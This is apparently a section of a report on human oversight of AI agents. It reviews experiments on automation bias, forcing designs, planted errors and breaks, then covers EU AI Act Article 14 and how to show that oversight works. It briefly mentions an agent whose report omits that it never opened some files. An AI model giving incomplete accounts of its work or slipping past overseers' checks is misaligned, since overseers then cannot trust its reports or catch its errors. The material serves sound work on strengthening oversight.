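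Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs. They analysed answers from 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. In the first design, people answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either saw the AI's answer and an explanation immediately or had no AI. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove, and how they rated the task and the system from 1 to 5.

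| Measure | No AI | AI's answer shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Difficulty of the task | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Complexity of the system | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs helped people resist bad advice, but nearly half still followed it, and people without the AI did much better on those questions. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which works best.

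Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests a cost in false alarms. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so people's success when it was right can be estimated as

(overall success − 0.25 × success when the AI was wrong) ÷ 0.75

This gives a rough estimate of 72% when people saw the AI's answer immediately and 67% with the forcing designs. People apparently rejected some good advice along with the bad. The forcing designs could still be worthwhile where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

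People found the task no harder with the forcing designs but rated the system as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did worst with the systems they liked and trusted most, so a company that designs for user satisfaction may remove the features that protect its users. In those cases, the forcing designs significantly improved performance on the whole task of choosing both ingredients only for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

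People who use agents usually face a long plan instead of a single answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, one group answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

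The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing load as measured by the NASA-TLX questionnaire, although people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds may have been no better, or even worse. This is one of the few experiments to measure effort, missed errors and false alarms (sound drafts that people rejected) together.

The result needs to be replicated. Only 45 people completed the version with questions about assumptions, compared with 60 for the version without questions. If less patient people dropped out of the first group, those who remained may have been more careful anyway. Errors were also far more common than they should be in real work. Finally, a language model wrote the questions in advance from the plan. If an agent's own model wrote them during a task, it might leave out an assumption it had not identified.

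### Planted errors, manual turns and breaks

Airport security screeners look for weapons that rarely appear. To help them, software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of real bags, then quickly tells the screener whether they noticed. This makes targets less rare and shows how many each person catches.

In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people missing targets that appeared in only 1% or 2% of pictures. Most failed, but a short period of retraining with frequent targets and full feedback worked. The benefit continued after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. Rarity mainly makes people reluctant to report a target, so reversing its effect should produce more false alarms as well as more hits.

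An employer could plant errors in an agent's work, as Anthropic did with its testers, provided that nobody could carry out the harmful action. The overseer would have more to review, and might learn to recognise planted errors that look different from real ones. Measuring the overseer's catch rate reliably would also take many planted errors. If someone catches 12 of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Pooling results from ten similar overseers narrows the range to 53% to 67%, which is precise enough to judge the team, but it doesn't measure any one member.

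Handing a task back to people now and then can also restore their attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people fly a simulator in three half-hour sessions while automation monitored the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, some participants took over the gauges for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than before. However, people have to do an extra task by hand during those ten minutes.

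A developer could similarly fix an occasional bug without an agent. This might help maintain skill as well as attention, but it isn't guaranteed to. The Polish doctors who found fewer adenomas after they started using AI still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it.

Rotation gives people a rest by moving them to other work. European aviation rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time, followed by at least ten minutes away from them. Mackworth's clock test supports breaks of this kind, but overseeing an agent is harder to hand over than baggage screening, because a new overseer has to learn what the agent is meant to do and what it has already done. If that takes ten minutes of every half-hour shift, a third of the time goes on catching up. Handovers therefore make more sense between tasks than in the middle of one.

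### Proposals still to be tested

Mitchell and colleagues list these ideas and many others for the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Their paper doesn't test any of the ideas. The table divides some of them into those with experimental support, mostly from other kinds of work, and those that rest on argument.

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the agent's recommendation | Meal experiment |
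| Ask what assumption an approval rests on | Experiment with writing plans |
| Plant known errors | Visual-search experiments |
| Alternate between assisted and unassisted work | Flight simulation |
| Review related actions together as one set of changes | Argument |
| Watch for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant | Argument |
| Watch whether reviewers still ask for information when the stakes rise | Argument, new in this paper |
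| Watch whether the agent's writing style changes as its user tires | Argument, new in this paper |
| Choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work | Argument about incentives |

There is some weak evidence that reviewing related changes together would help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of agent action without close review. But this may be because careful developers tend both to inspect comparisons and to review agent actions closely.

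Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. The numbers may also become unreliable once they are targets, because a reviewer whose employer checks how long each review takes can leave the window open while doing something else.

The incentives may be easier to fix. Mitchell and colleagues suggest dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, such as the goal of doubling pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied. But assigning the review to someone who doesn't benefit from the feature has a drawback, because the user who wants it often best understands what the agent was supposed to build.

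They also recommend using several measures together. But in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, two sets of questions worked no better than one and may have worked worse. Combining different kinds of measure, such as a sandbox and regular breaks, may avoid this problem because they don't take up the same few minutes of thought.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, which would normally include an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that edits a company's website. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

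Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to stop the system with a button or something similar. The Act also requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement fits the evidence least well, because neither training nor instructions reliably prevent the bias. A warning in a manual is therefore unlikely to change much. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

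For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each catches 80% of wrong matches independently, together they catch 96%. The gain is smaller if both are likely to be fooled by the same blurred photograph. Checking each match also takes twice as many people, and if each person independently rejects 5% of correct matches, together they reject almost 10%.

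These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but amendments that came into force in July postponed them, according to the *National Law Review* article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

### Showing that oversight works

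In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role.

A developer can fail to meet any of these conditions while still clicking "approve". They lack power over an email the agent has already sent, and they lack access to the facts if the agent's report omits that it never opened some files. Exhaustion can weaken their self-control, and someone whose bonus depends on releasing features quickly may not have the right intentions. An interface can improve the first two conditions, but the last two depend much more on the employer. The conditions help identify why oversight might fail, but they can't be used to predict how many errors an overseer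 who meets them will catch.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggested otherwise. He argued that such policies can do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and letting the agency and the seller avoid responsibility for it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

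Green was writing about governments, and a full public review would be excessive for an agent that formats reports. But his central demand also makes sense for a company that relies on human approval to protect its customers' data. The company could plant errors and count how many its overseers catch and how many harmless actions they block. It could repeat the test when the agent or the workload changes, since earlier results may not apply to an agent that makes different mistakes.

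### Why keep human review?

People often have information that a model lacks. Wang and colleagues point out that a user who asks an agent to "fix this bug" hasn't said which risks they would accept. They cite research in which agents that could ask questions succeeded at up to 74% more tasks than agents that couldn't. They argue that a direct instruction, such as allowing an agent to read only one folder, is more reliable than a model's guess about what the user wants.

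Wang and colleagues add that the industry has already settled the matter in practice, since none of the 21 products they examined in April 2026 used a model to judge whether actions matched the user's intentions. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's March 2026 account of auto mode, which describes such a check. Wang and colleagues' other arguments don't depend on this claim, but they give more support to asking people what they want than to asking them to approve shell commands.

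Mitchell and colleagues argue that better-trained models will not make oversight unnecessary, because different users want different things and some failures are unavoidable in a system flexible enough to serve them all. Besides catching errors, careful review gives models that learn from human approval a better example to follow.

A person can focus on the actions that can't be undone instead of checking everything. Suppose that 80 of 10,000 actions can't be undone, in line with Anthropic's estimate of 0.8%. Reviewing all 10,000 for one minute each would take about 167 hours, while reviewing those 80 for five minutes each would take less than seven. The longer reviews would also give the reviewer time to find out what each action will do.
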